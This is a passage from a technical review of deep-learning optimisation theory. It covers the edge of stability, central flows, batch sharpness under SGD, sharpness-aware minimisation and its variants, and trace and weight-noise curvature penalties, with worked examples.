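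With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. A run on a quadratic would have diverged, but this one entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 and the loss fluctuated from step to step while falling over the long run.

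Another experiment separates the effect of the step size from that of the loss surface. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the run reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at iteration 6,000. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped only at the new limit of 300. Sharper regions with lower loss were therefore reachable before the cut, and only the larger step size had kept gradient descent from entering them.

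Smaller steps avoid the edge of stability but slow training. In one comparison with the cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 iterations with a step size small enough to never reach the limit, and 1,000 with a larger one. For standard architectures trained on all of CIFAR-10, the stable step sizes were too small to be practical.

Progressive sharpening is an empirical regularity that is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as predictions become confident. Researchers cannot yet explain why progressive sharpening happens, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues do not claim that sharpness at the edge of stability affects test accuracy.

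### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The quadratic approximation accounts for the growing oscillation but contains nothing to stop it. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the next term of the Taylor expansion does. Write S(w) for the sharpness at w and, from here on, u for the top eigenvector of the Hessian instead of the example's first weight. If the parameters sit a distance x along u from a reference point w̄, the gradient there is

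∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS u + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with x, so it produces the oscillation. The last term exists because the curvature along u varies with position, and it contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. A gradient step therefore includes the move −½ηx²∇S, a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. The drift of label-noise SGD has the same form, half a variance times the gradient of a curvature, but there the parameters are kept off the valley floor by random labels instead of instability.

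Three further quantities turn this into a simple model. Let y = S − 2/η be the excess over the limit. Let α = −∇L·∇S be the rate at which descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖² measure how strongly a given oscillation lowers it (this β has nothing to do with momentum). Then, approximately,

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Starting from a small x, the two updates produce a cycle:

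1. While x is small, y rises by ηα at each step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is positive, x flips sign at every step and grows exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the second update turns negative and the sharpness falls.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, y becomes negative, and x shrinks until the sharpness can rise again.

After a change of variables, the continuous version of this model is the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey system. The oscillation and the excess sharpness circle an equilibrium at x² = 2α/β, y = 0, so neither grows without bound.

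In the two-parameter example, the loss gradient is zero at every minimum, so α is zero there and nothing pushes the sharpness back up. With α = 0, the continuous model keeps y² + ½βx² constant. A run that begins with a tiny x and a sharpness 0.34 above the limit must therefore end about 0.34 below it, as the middle row of the table shows. In a neural network, progressive sharpening continues and brings the sharpness back to the limit.

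Damian, Nichani and Lee prove that, under conditions they check on standard networks, gradient descent at the edge of stability stays close to the path of minimising L subject to S ≤ 2/η. The proof covers the case where one eigenvalue is unstable and the next is clearly below 2/η.

### The central flow

Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η together. Their oscillations then interact, often chaotically, and a step-by-step analysis becomes very hard. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the difficulty by describing only the time-averaged path. Averaged over the oscillation, x is zero and x² has some value σ²(t), a variance that has no connection with the label noise of the last section. Averaging the expanded gradient leaves

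dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²(t)∇S]

The size of σ² is still unknown. Along this flow the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Experiments show that the sharpness stays at the limit, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues set this rate to zero and solve:

σ²(t) = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

In the notation of the cycle this is 2α/β, the squared oscillation at the balance point. Putting it back into the flow gives

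dw/dt = −η[∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²) ∇S]

The subtracted term is the component of ∇L along ∇S, so the flow is gradient flow projected onto the surface S = 2/η, where the sharpness stays constant. If the loss gradient alone would lower the sharpness, σ² becomes zero, and the flow becomes ordinary gradient flow again and leaves the edge.

The step size therefore sets both the speed of the motion and the position of the boundary. The boundary determines the value of σ², which is not chosen by hand. The loss along the central flow never rises, but it falls more slowly than under gradient flow because the projection discards part of the gradient. The loss at the actual iterates is higher by about σ²/η because they lie on the valley walls, while the central flow follows the floor.

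When several directions are unstable, Cohen, Damian and colleagues replace σ² with a covariance matrix Σ(t). This matrix is nonzero only along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have reached the limit, and it keeps those eigenvalues from rising further. They tested this on a small vision transformer with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and η = 0.01. One eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved further and further from ordinary gradient flow, and Σ(t) matched the measured variance of the oscillations.

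These tests are stronger evidence than the derivation, which is informal. The central flow becomes less accurate at larger step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. On some problems, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error, the third-order expansion is too inaccurate and the errors add up over a long run.

The same experiments test the small-step modified loss L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². While a convolutional network was still in the stable regime, gradient flow on the modified loss tracked gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow, which was already close. At the edge of stability, both drifted steadily away from gradient descent's path, but the central flow did not. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow in these networks therefore comes from oscillation at the edge, and little comes from the squared-gradient penalty. These results are for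 full-batch training without momentum and do not test the mini-batch penalty of Smith and colleagues.

Other continuous models of the edge have followed. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the central flow to one of them, rod flow, which treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod. They derive both flows from a function of the two iterates,

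L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

which Litman introduced earlier in 2026 as the edge coupling. Its critical points are the points where gradient descent stands still and the pairs between which it bounces for ever. Rod flow averages out only the flipping from side to side, and so still shows the slower rise and fall of the cycle. The central flow averages out both. Regis and Chewi recover the projected gradient flow from the edge coupling, with Σ as the multiplier that enforces the constraint, and derive central flows for momentum and Adam. Their models are for full-batch training. An equivalent of the central flow for SGD was still an open problem when Cohen, Damian and colleagues wrote.

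### Batch sharpness

When SGD trains a network with small batches, the full-batch sharpness levels off below 2/η, and the smaller the batch, the lower the level. Full-batch sharpness is then a poor guide to stability, because, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains, every step follows a sampled loss with its own gradient and its own Hessian. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a quantity that does settle at the limit. With g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B, the batch sharpness is

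E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

This is the average curvature that a step meets along its own direction, with more weight on batches that have large gradients. The link to 2/η is short. A step −ηg_B changes the loss on its own batch by

−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B

to second order, and the average of this over batches is zero when the batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, the average step raises the loss on the very batch that produced it. For full-batch gradient descent oscillating along the top eigenvector, batch sharpness is simply λ_max.

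SGD can oscillate without having reached a limit on curvature. With a fixed step size, gradient noise makes the parameters jitter even in a flat quadratic bowl. Andreyev and Beneventano show that whenever this jitter is steady, the ratio E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]/‖∇L‖², where H is the full-batch Hessian, is also about 2/η. The ratio stayed near 2/η through most of training, including while the sharpness was still rising, so it cannot identify when SGD reaches the curvature limit.

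One way to test which measure of sharpness the step size limits is to change the settings partway through training. Raising the step size or shrinking the batch made the loss spike if the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, but not otherwise. The full-batch λ_max was below both the old and new limits when these spikes occurred, so a rule based on λ_max would have predicted no change. Lowering the step size restarted progressive sharpening, but λ_max then settled lower than in a run that used the small step from the beginning. The final sharpness under SGD therefore depends on the history of the run as well as on η and b.

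Batch sharpness levelled off at 2/η across batch sizes and step sizes in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, all trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues found looser agreement in their network. With 2/η at 200 and a batch size of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183, while full-batch sharpness was about 200. They compute batch sharpness by averaging a ratio over batches instead of dividing one average by another, which may account for some of the difference.

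Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that SGD becomes unstable on a quadratic approximation once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η. In the two-input example, batch sharpness at batch size 1 is 1.4 times the full-batch sharpness. With η = 0.2, a minimum of sharpness 7.5 therefore has a batch sharpness of 10.5, above the 2/η limit of 10, yet the expected squared error there still shrinks by 19 per cent a step. The average step stops lowering its own batch's loss when batch sharpness reaches 2/η, but in this model SGD loses stability at a slightly higher batch sharpness. Measurements in networks show that the two thresholds are close in practice, but they cover only image classification with plain SGD, mostly with squared error. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* extends the analysis to momentum.

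### How far below the limit the full-batch sharpness settles

Liao and colleagues derive a formula for the level at which λ_max settles under SGD by adding gradient noise to the cycle of Damian, Nichani and Lee:

S ≈ 2/η − ηβσ_u²/(4α)

Here α and β are the rates defined above, for progressive sharpening and for the restoring effect of oscillation, and σ_u² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the top eigenvector u. Noise changes the update for x to

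x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the noise along u, with mean zero and variance σ_u². In a steady state two averages must stay constant. For y to have a constant mean, the oscillation must satisfy E[x²] = 2α/β, exactly as without noise. For x² to have a constant mean,

E[x²] = (1 + ηȳ)² E[x²] + η²σ_u²

where ȳ is the mean of y. If ηȳ is small, (1 + ηȳ)² is about 1 + 2ηȳ, and solving gives ȳ = −ηβσ_u²/(4α). In words, holding the sharpness down against progressive sharpening takes a fixed amount of oscillation. Noise supplies part of it, so instability has to supply less, and the balance lies at a sharpness where the oscillation would die out if left alone.

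The derivation treats α and β as constants, ignores any correlation between x and y, and requires α to be well above zero. As α approaches zero, the predicted gap grows without bound and no steady state exists, so the noise keeps lowering the sharpness, as label noise does on the manifold of minima.

Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01 and squared error. In a fully connected network, sharpness settled at 207.8 under full-batch gradient descent, slightly above the limit of 200. Under SGD, it settled at 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and at 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it dropped from 202 with the full batch to 131 with batches of 50. The noise variance σ_u² and the gap should both scale as 1/b. In the fully connected network, the gap from the full-batch level scaled as b^−1.27 and the variance as b^−1.21.

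The theory predicts that the gap grows with η when α and β are held fixed, but at a batch size of 200 the measured gap fell from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β, which depend on where training settles. They could not check this explanation properly because α was often negative when measured at the oscillating iterates, whereas the theory uses its value on the smooth reference path. The tests therefore support the predicted dependence on batch size but do not test the absolute size of the gap.

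Andreyev and Beneventano's results conflict with the formula in two places. First, they plotted the gap between 2/η and λ_max against batch size for several architectures and step sizes and found no consistent power law. The baseline may explain part of this, since Liao and colleagues subtract from the measured full-batch level instead of from 2/η. The second conflict is over the mechanism. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which perturbs the Hessian as well as the gradient, kept λ_max well below 2/η, as SGD does, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient alone did not. The formula contains only the variance of the gradient, so it implies that Gaussian noise of the right size along u should also lower the sharpness. If the experiment holds up more widely, the variation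 of the Hessian between batches must be part of the explanation, as it is in the two-input example.

The loss function also matters. When Liao and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with cross-entropy, the sharpness peaked at roughly 85 to 105, about half the limit of 2/η, and then fell to between 14 and 18. Full-batch gradient descent and SGD at every batch size they tried ended at the same level, so the limit did not constrain the sharpness in that experiment.

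## Sharpness-aware minimisation: what it aims at and what it penalises

With the cross-entropy loss, the limit that the step size η puts on sharpness may never take effect, as in the last experiment of Liao and colleagues. SAM doesn't rely on that limit, because its objective is itself higher in sharp regions. The perturbation radius ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood the objective covers.

### The objective and its two approximations

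Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the parameters:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

The inner maximum equals L(w) plus the most the loss can rise within the ball, and SAM uses this rise as its measure of sharpness. The objective also includes an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights. SAM was motivated by a theorem that, under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is, with high probability, at most this maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

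Finding the true maximum over a ball in millions of dimensions at every step would take too much computation, so Foret and colleagues made two approximations.

1. They replaced L(w + ε) inside the ball by its linear approximation L(w) + ε·∇L(w). This is highest at the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient, at ε̂ = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖.
2. The point w + ε̂ moves when w moves, so the exact derivative of L(w + ε̂) has two parts: the gradient of L at the shifted point, and a term for the change in ε̂. They dropped the second part, which involves the Hessian.

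The resulting algorithm needs two gradients per step, about twice the computation of SGD:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch B of b examples
    g  = gradient of the batch loss at w
    e  = ρ · g / ‖g‖
    g' = gradient of the batch loss at w + e
    w  = w − η · g'
```

In the original experiments, SAM cut the test error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3 to 18.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs, because SAM computes an extra gradient at each step. In a WideResNet they trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

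The second approximation, which drops a term from the gradient, would be harmless without the first, although it looks cruder. The dropped term matters only because the linearised ε̂ is not the exact maximiser. If it were, a small change in ε̂ would not change the perturbed loss to first order, and the term would be zero. Restoring the term should therefore give a better gradient, but when Foret and colleagues did so in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

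### Three notions of sharpness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sharpness that the literature on SAM had tended to treat as one. Each is the rise in loss after a step of length ρ. Worst-direction sharpness is the rise for a step in the worst direction, and average-direction sharpness is the average rise for a random step, as described in the Background. Ascent-direction sharpness is the rise for a step along the gradient.

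SAM's objective contains worst-direction sharpness, and its first approximation replaces this with ascent-direction sharpness. To first order in ρ, both equal the gradient penalty ρ‖∇L‖. This penalty is zero at every minimum, so the choice among minima depends on the ρ² terms. The table shows what each kind of sharpness selects when ρ is small, using three hypothetical minima with equal loss and two non-zero Hessian eigenvalues each.

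| Notion | Quantity that decides | A: 10 and 1 | B: 6 and 5 | C: 7 and 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Ascent direction | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | 1 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Average direction | Trace | 11 | 11 | 9 | C |

The worst and average cases follow directly from the expansions in the Background. The ascent case is odd because it selects the minimum with the steepest wall. The gradient is zero at a minimum and has no direction, so the value of the ascent-direction loss there has to come from nearby points. Near a minimum the gradient is about H times the displacement, so its direction varies around the minimum. An optimiser can therefore lower the ascent-direction loss by moving to a point where the gradient lies along the gentlest of the curved directions. A step uphill from there raises the loss only a little, however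 steep the other directions are.

The term that SAM drops is what would push the parameters to such a spot. Write ĝ for the gradient divided by its length. Near a minimum, with H treated as constant, the dropped term is

(ρ²/‖∇L‖) · H(I − ĝĝᵀ)Hĝ

which is the gradient of ½ρ²ĝᵀHĝ, half of ρ² times the curvature in the direction ĝ. Descending along it turns ĝ towards gentler directions, and the push becomes stronger as the gradient shrinks. This may be why restoring the term hurt in the experiment of Foret and colleagues. Without it, Wen and colleagues prove, the full-batch algorithm lowers the largest eigenvalue, as the original objective intended. Linearising the maximum changes which minima the objective favours, and dropping the derivative happens to undo the damage.

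### SAM on a quadratic: the bounce

Take again the one-parameter loss ½λx², with curvature λ. The normalised gradient is just the sign of x, so SAM's update is

x ← (1 − ηλ)x − ηλρ·sign(x)

Far from the minimum the last term is negligible and SAM behaves like gradient descent. Close to it, the last term keeps its size while x shrinks, so x overshoots to the other side. It then settles into a bounce between +a and −a. Setting the next value of x to −a gives

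a = ηρλ/(2 − ηλ)

At the balanced minimum of the two-parameter example, λ = 2. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 (the default Foret and colleagues recommend), the oscillation has an amplitude of 0.0056, and the loss at either end is about 0.00003. Gradient descent with the same step size would shrink the error by a fifth per step and converge, so the oscillation is not caused by exceeding the stability limit 2/η.

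SAM's oscillation around the minimum comes from its objective. For the one-dimensional quadratic loss ½λx², the uphill direction is also the worst direction, so SAM's update is exactly gradient descent on ½λ(|x| + ρ)². This function has its minimum at zero, but with a kink instead of a rounded bottom. The slope's magnitude is at least λρ on either side, so a fixed step size eventually carries x across zero.

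With several curved directions, SAM ends up bouncing along the steepest one. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call this bouncing across the ravine. Let gᵢ be the component of the gradient along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. On a quadratic loss, one SAM step gives

gᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖g‖) gᵢ

The component gets smaller in size only while the gradient norm ‖g‖ is above a threshold,

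cᵢ = ηρλᵢ²/(2 − ηλᵢ)

and the steepest direction has the highest threshold. As the gradient shrinks, its component along the top eigenvector is the first to stop shrinking. That component then holds ‖g‖ at its own threshold, which is still above the threshold of every other component, so the others die out. With eigenvalues 2 and 1 and the settings above, each step multiplies the first component by −1 and the second by 0.45. After ten steps the second is down by a factor of about 3,000, and the gradient points along the top eigenvector.

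Bartlett and colleagues prove that this happens from almost every random start if η is below 1/(2λ_max) and the largest eigenvalue is unique. Their proof flips the sign of the parameters at every other step, which turns SAM into gradient descent on a different function whose only minima are the two ends of the bounce. Wen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for η below 1/λ_max, and show that the gradient also aligns with the top eigenvector for general losses near a manifold of minima. This alignment comes from SAM's update rule rather than from the min-max problem, whose solution on a quadratic is the quadratic's minimum.

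### The drift towards flatter minima

On a quadratic the bounce does nothing useful. When the curvature varies along the valley, each bounce also moves the parameters sideways. The previous section expanded the gradient at a distance x up the valley wall and found a term ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, with the same sign on both walls. SAM evaluates its gradient at distance a + ρ from the valley floor, which simplifies to 2ρ/(2 − ηλ). Over two steps the large movements across the valley cancel, and at each step there remains

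−(ηρ²/2) · (2/(2 − ηλ))² · ∇λ_max

plus smaller terms. This is the result of Bartlett and colleagues. When ηλ is small the middle factor is 1, leaving the formula of Wen and colleagues, −(ηρ²/2)∇λ_max. At the edge of stability, gradient descent lowers sharpness by the same mechanism, but there the oscillation exists only because the sharpness has reached 2/η. In SAM, ρ guarantees a minimum distance from the valley floor at any sharpness. Each step therefore performs a small amount of gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue, which involves third derivatives of the loss, using only two ordinary gradients.

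On the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)², where u and v are again the two weights, SAM can start next to the minimum (3, 1/3) but not exactly there, because the normalised gradient is undefined where the gradient is zero. The sharpness u² + v² is 9.11, and it changes along the curve uv = 1 at a rate of 5.9 per unit of distance. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, ηρ²/2 is 0.000125, so the small-step formula gives a drift of about 0.0007 per step. But ηλ is 0.91 here, which is not small, and the factor (2/(2 − ηλ))² of about 3.4 raises the drift to about 0.0025 per step. Carrying out the updates by hand gives the same figure. The bounce is also larger, with an amplitude of 0.042 and a loss of 0.008 at its ends.

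Gradient descent with η = 0.1 would stay at this minimum, since its sharpness is well below the limit of 20. Under SAM the imbalance u² − v² shrinks at each step by a fraction of about

8ηρ²/(2 − ηλ)²

where λ is the current sharpness. At the start this is 0.17 per cent, and it falls to 0.06 per cent near the balanced point. The sharpness reaches 2.03 after about 4,400 steps. There is only one curved direction in this example, so the gradient is aligned with it from the beginning and the drift starts at once.

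The theorem of Wen and colleagues describes the general case in two phases:

1. SAM follows gradient flow on the training loss until it comes within a distance of order ηρ of the manifold of minima. This takes on the order of ln(1/ρ)/η steps.
2. SAM stays within that distance and follows the flow that descends λ_max along the manifold. This takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps.

With the example's settings, the two time scales are 30 and 4,000 steps, so most of the flattening happens long after the training loss has levelled off.

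The proof assumes that the largest eigenvalue is unique on the manifold and that both η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η are small. Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs met the condition on ρ/η reasonably well at the start, with η = 1.0 and ρ = 0.05, but their schedule then lowered η towards zero while ρ stayed fixed, so ρ was many times larger than η by the end. Bartlett and colleagues' formula needs no such condition, but it describes a single step from a point already on the bounce, so it doesn't establish that the drift continues over a whole run.

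### How many examples share a perturbation

All of this concerns full-batch SAM, but in practice SAM computes each perturbation from a batch or part of one. When Foret and colleagues trained on several accelerators in parallel, each accelerator computed its own uphill step from its own m examples, and only the final gradients were averaged. The group size m can therefore be set separately from the batch size b. On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they found that smaller groups tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured over groups of m examples, called m-sharpness, also predicted the gap between training and test performance better as m fell.

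Wen and colleagues prove a theorem for SAM with a batch size of 1 (m = 1), on a network that has a single output and fits every example exactly. The Hessian of one example's loss then has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so near the manifold that example's gradient automatically aligns with the one curved direction. Each step therefore moves the parameters down the gradient of that eigenvalue. The average of these eigenvalues over the examples is the trace of the full Hessian, so SAM with batch size 1 lowers the trace, on the same time scale of 1/(ηρ²) steps. Among the three minima in the table, full-batch SAM would favour B, and SAM with batch size 1 would favour C.

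Wen and colleagues illustrated the difference on a loss with four parameters,

F₁(x₁, x₂)·x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂)·x₄²

where F₁ is always larger than F₂. The minima are the points with x₃ = x₄ = 0, and F₁ and F₂ set the curvature across them. Full-batch SAM moved to the point where F₁ is smallest. Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss went to the smallest F₂, and SAM with batch size 1, with each term as one example's loss, went to the smallest sum.

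No comparable result covers the group sizes people use. Two examples can have different top eigenvectors, and then no parameter setting aligns both gradients with their top eigenvectors. With several examples in a group, the direction of the shared gradient depends on where noise has moved the parameters, so a theory would have to describe the long-run distribution of that direction.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a simple model under a variant of SAM without normalisation. According to Wen and colleagues, they showed that the regularisation is stronger with batch size 1 than with the full batch, and suggested this as the reason smaller groups generalise better. Wen and colleagues instead suggest that the reason is the kind of sharpness penalised. The generalisation bound behind SAM is based on the average loss under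 random perturbations, and the worst case enters only as an upper bound on that average. Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference*, observe the same in the proofs for SAM and two of its variants, where the maximum appears only in the last step and stopping earlier gives a stronger guarantee for the average. If the bound explains SAM's success, lowering the trace should be better than lowering λ_max, and SAM with small groups comes closer to lowering the trace.

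Wen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in that argument. The bound applies to a network with randomly perturbed weights and a finite ρ, whereas their theorems describe the unperturbed network as ρ goes to zero. Raising ρ with a large group would help distinguish the two explanations. It should recover much of the benefit if small groups help because the regularisation is stronger, but not if they help because they penalise the trace.

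### What normalising the gradient does

Many theoretical papers on SAM simplify the analysis by dropping the division by ‖∇L‖ and moving uphill by ρ∇L. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023) show in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this changes the algorithm.

One benefit of normalising SAM's uphill step is stability. Early in training the gradient is large, so an unnormalised step can land far from the current parameters, at a point where the gradient is enormous. For strongly convex losses, Dai and colleagues prove that normalised SAM stays bounded for every ρ whenever gradient descent converges with the same step size. The unnormalised version can diverge at smaller step sizes, and does so more easily as ρ grows. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern early in training with two networks on CIFAR-10.

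The other change concerns the drift. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so the unnormalised uphill step is small too. On the quadratic the update becomes

x ← (1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ))x

If this factor is between −1 and 1, x shrinks to zero, so there is no lasting bounce and the sideways movement fades. Dai and colleagues analyse losses of the form ℓ(xy), where ℓ is lowest at zero, so both axes consist of minima and the sharpness at a point (0, y) is proportional to y². With a large enough step size, gradient descent stops at about y² = 2/η. Unnormalised SAM stops where (1 + ρy²)y² = 2/η, and normalised SAM continues until it is near the origin, the flattest point. For η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, gradient descent would stop at y² = 5 and unnormalised SAM at 3.7.

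For a wider class of losses, the total distance unnormalised SAM can travel from a point is provably at most a multiple of the square root of the remaining loss there. So once the training loss is close to its minimum, unnormalised SAM can hardly move along the manifold of minima.

They also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from the memorised solution with 48 per cent test accuracy that Damian, Ma and Lee had used in their label-noise experiment. Test accuracy stayed at 48 per cent under ordinary training, but rose steadily under normalised SAM while training accuracy remained at 100 per cent. Unnormalised SAM stayed at the starting solution when ρ was small and left the manifold of minima when ρ was large. SAM can thus move a network along its minima without label noise.

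Dai and colleagues go further and say that SAM's ability to keep drifting is independent of ρ. In their model, ρ doesn't affect where SAM ends up, but the drift speed is proportional to ρ², so halving ρ means SAM takes four times as many steps to get there. A training run of fixed length may end before it does.

It is also unclear how much normalisation matters when training starts from random weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it and found similar performance. Perhaps mini-batch gradients stay large enough during most of that training for the unnormalised step to have an effect, whereas the test from the memorised solution starts where gradients are nearly zero.

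### A more faithful approximation

SAM's uphill point is still only a rough guess at the worst point in the ball. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) plotted the loss of a ResNet-18 during SAM training on CIFAR-100, in the plane that contains the gradients at the current parameters and at the uphill point. When applied from the current parameters, the gradient from the uphill point pointed closer to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at the current parameters did. It was still often well off, and its accuracy varied a great deal during training.

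For a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, the loss far enough from the current parameters is provably higher along the gradient taken after the uphill step than along the gradient at the current parameters, and higher still along some combination of the two. This is because the uphill step adds the term ρHĝ to the gradient, which tilts it towards directions of high curvature. Taking several uphill steps need not help. In a two-dimensional simulation, the gradient after two steps pointed less accurately towards high loss than the gradient after one, because the path had curved away from the starting point. This may explain why multi-step SAM has performed below expectations.

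Chen and Zhou's algorithm, XSAM, measures the loss at a fixed distance ρ_m along several directions between the uphill step and the gradient found at its end, then moves the parameters away from the point with the highest loss. At the highest point on the edge of a ball, the gradient points straight outwards, so moving away from that point is the same as gradient descent on Foret and colleagues' original objective. The best mixture of the two directions changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only occasionally. Training a DenseNet-121 on Tiny-ImageNet for 200 epochs took 16.55 hours with XSAM and 16.50 with SAM. Chen and Zhou report better test accuracy than existing SAM variants across the models and datasets they tried.

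XSAM searches only a two-dimensional slice of the ball and adds another hyperparameter, ρ_m. The one-step analysis also does not address which minima the method reaches. When the gradient is already aligned with the top eigenvector, the uphill step and the gradient at its end are parallel, so XSAM and SAM take the same step. According to the theory of Wen and colleagues, full-batch SAM stays in this state throughout its second phase. Any advantage of XSAM would therefore have to come from the approach to the manifold or from mini-batches whose gradients never align.

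## Penalties on the Hessian, the gradient norm and weight noise

SAM lowers curvature indirectly, by taking its gradient at perturbed weights, so which measure of curvature falls depends on the batch and on how the gradient aligns with the Hessian. The direct approach is to add a chosen measure of curvature to the loss and minimise the sum. This is difficult because the Hessian is so large. A single 4096 × 4096 weight matrix holds about 17 million weights, and the Hessian for those weights alone has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. All the methods in use therefore work with a few gradients instead of the full Hessian.

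### Estimating the trace with random vectors

The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in machine-learning software, gives it exactly, and the difference of two gradients gives it approximately:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + δv) − ∇L(w)] / δ

According to *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2025), an exact Hessian-vector product takes one to two times as long to compute as a gradient, even in large models.

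Hutchinson's estimator, from 1989, turns such products into an estimate of the trace. Draw a vector v whose entries are independent random signs, +1 or −1, and compute

vᵀHv = Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼHᵢⱼ

On average vᵢvⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the average of vᵀHv, which is Tr(H). On the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)², at the minimum (4, 1/4), the estimate is 18.06 when the signs agree and 14.06 when they differ, and the average is the true trace, 16.06. Gaussian entries also give the right average, but they add variance from the diagonal. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer random signs for transformers, whose Hessians are close to diagonal.

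A penalty needs the gradient of vᵀHv as well as its value. That gradient involves third derivatives, but a second difference approximates it:

∇(vᵀHv) ≈ [∇L(w + δv) − 2∇L(w) + ∇L(w − δv)] / δ²

To descend on L + (μ/2)Tr(H), where μ is the regularisation strength, multiply this by μ/2 and add ∇L(w). The update uses three gradients. If δ² = μ, the terms in ∇L(w) cancel and two gradients are enough:

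½[∇L(w + δv) + ∇L(w − δv)]

This is the gradient of the loss averaged over two opposite disturbances of the weights, which leads to an older method.

### Weight noise

Weight noise adds a random vector σε to the parameters before each gradient, with independent entries of variance σ², and then applies that gradient to the undisturbed parameters. The average loss that this procedure minimises is, to second order,

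E[L(w + σε)] ≈ L(w) + ½σ²Tr(H)

The linear term σε·∇L averages to zero, and the quadratic term is Hutchinson's estimator multiplied by ½σ². Weight noise needs one gradient per step, the same as SGD. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) found that the approximation was within 3 per cent of the measured rise in loss for trained networks.

Even so, weight noise improves test accuracy only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on three image datasets, Gaussian weight noise beat plain SGD by 0.3 to 0.6 points. They suspected that the linear term, which is zero on average but not in any one step, limited the gain. In the two-parameter loss, at the balanced minimum with σ = 0.1, the penalty contributes a gradient of length 0.014, while the random part σHε has a typical length of 0.2, about fourteen times as much.

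Taking the gradient at both w + σε and w − σε cancels the linear term exactly. On the same three datasets, this two-sided version beat SGD by 1.4 to 4.9 points, though it requires two gradients. With the same number of gradients, an opposite pair of perturbations gave 3.6 points more test accuracy on average than two independent ones, so the cancellation accounts for much of the gain.

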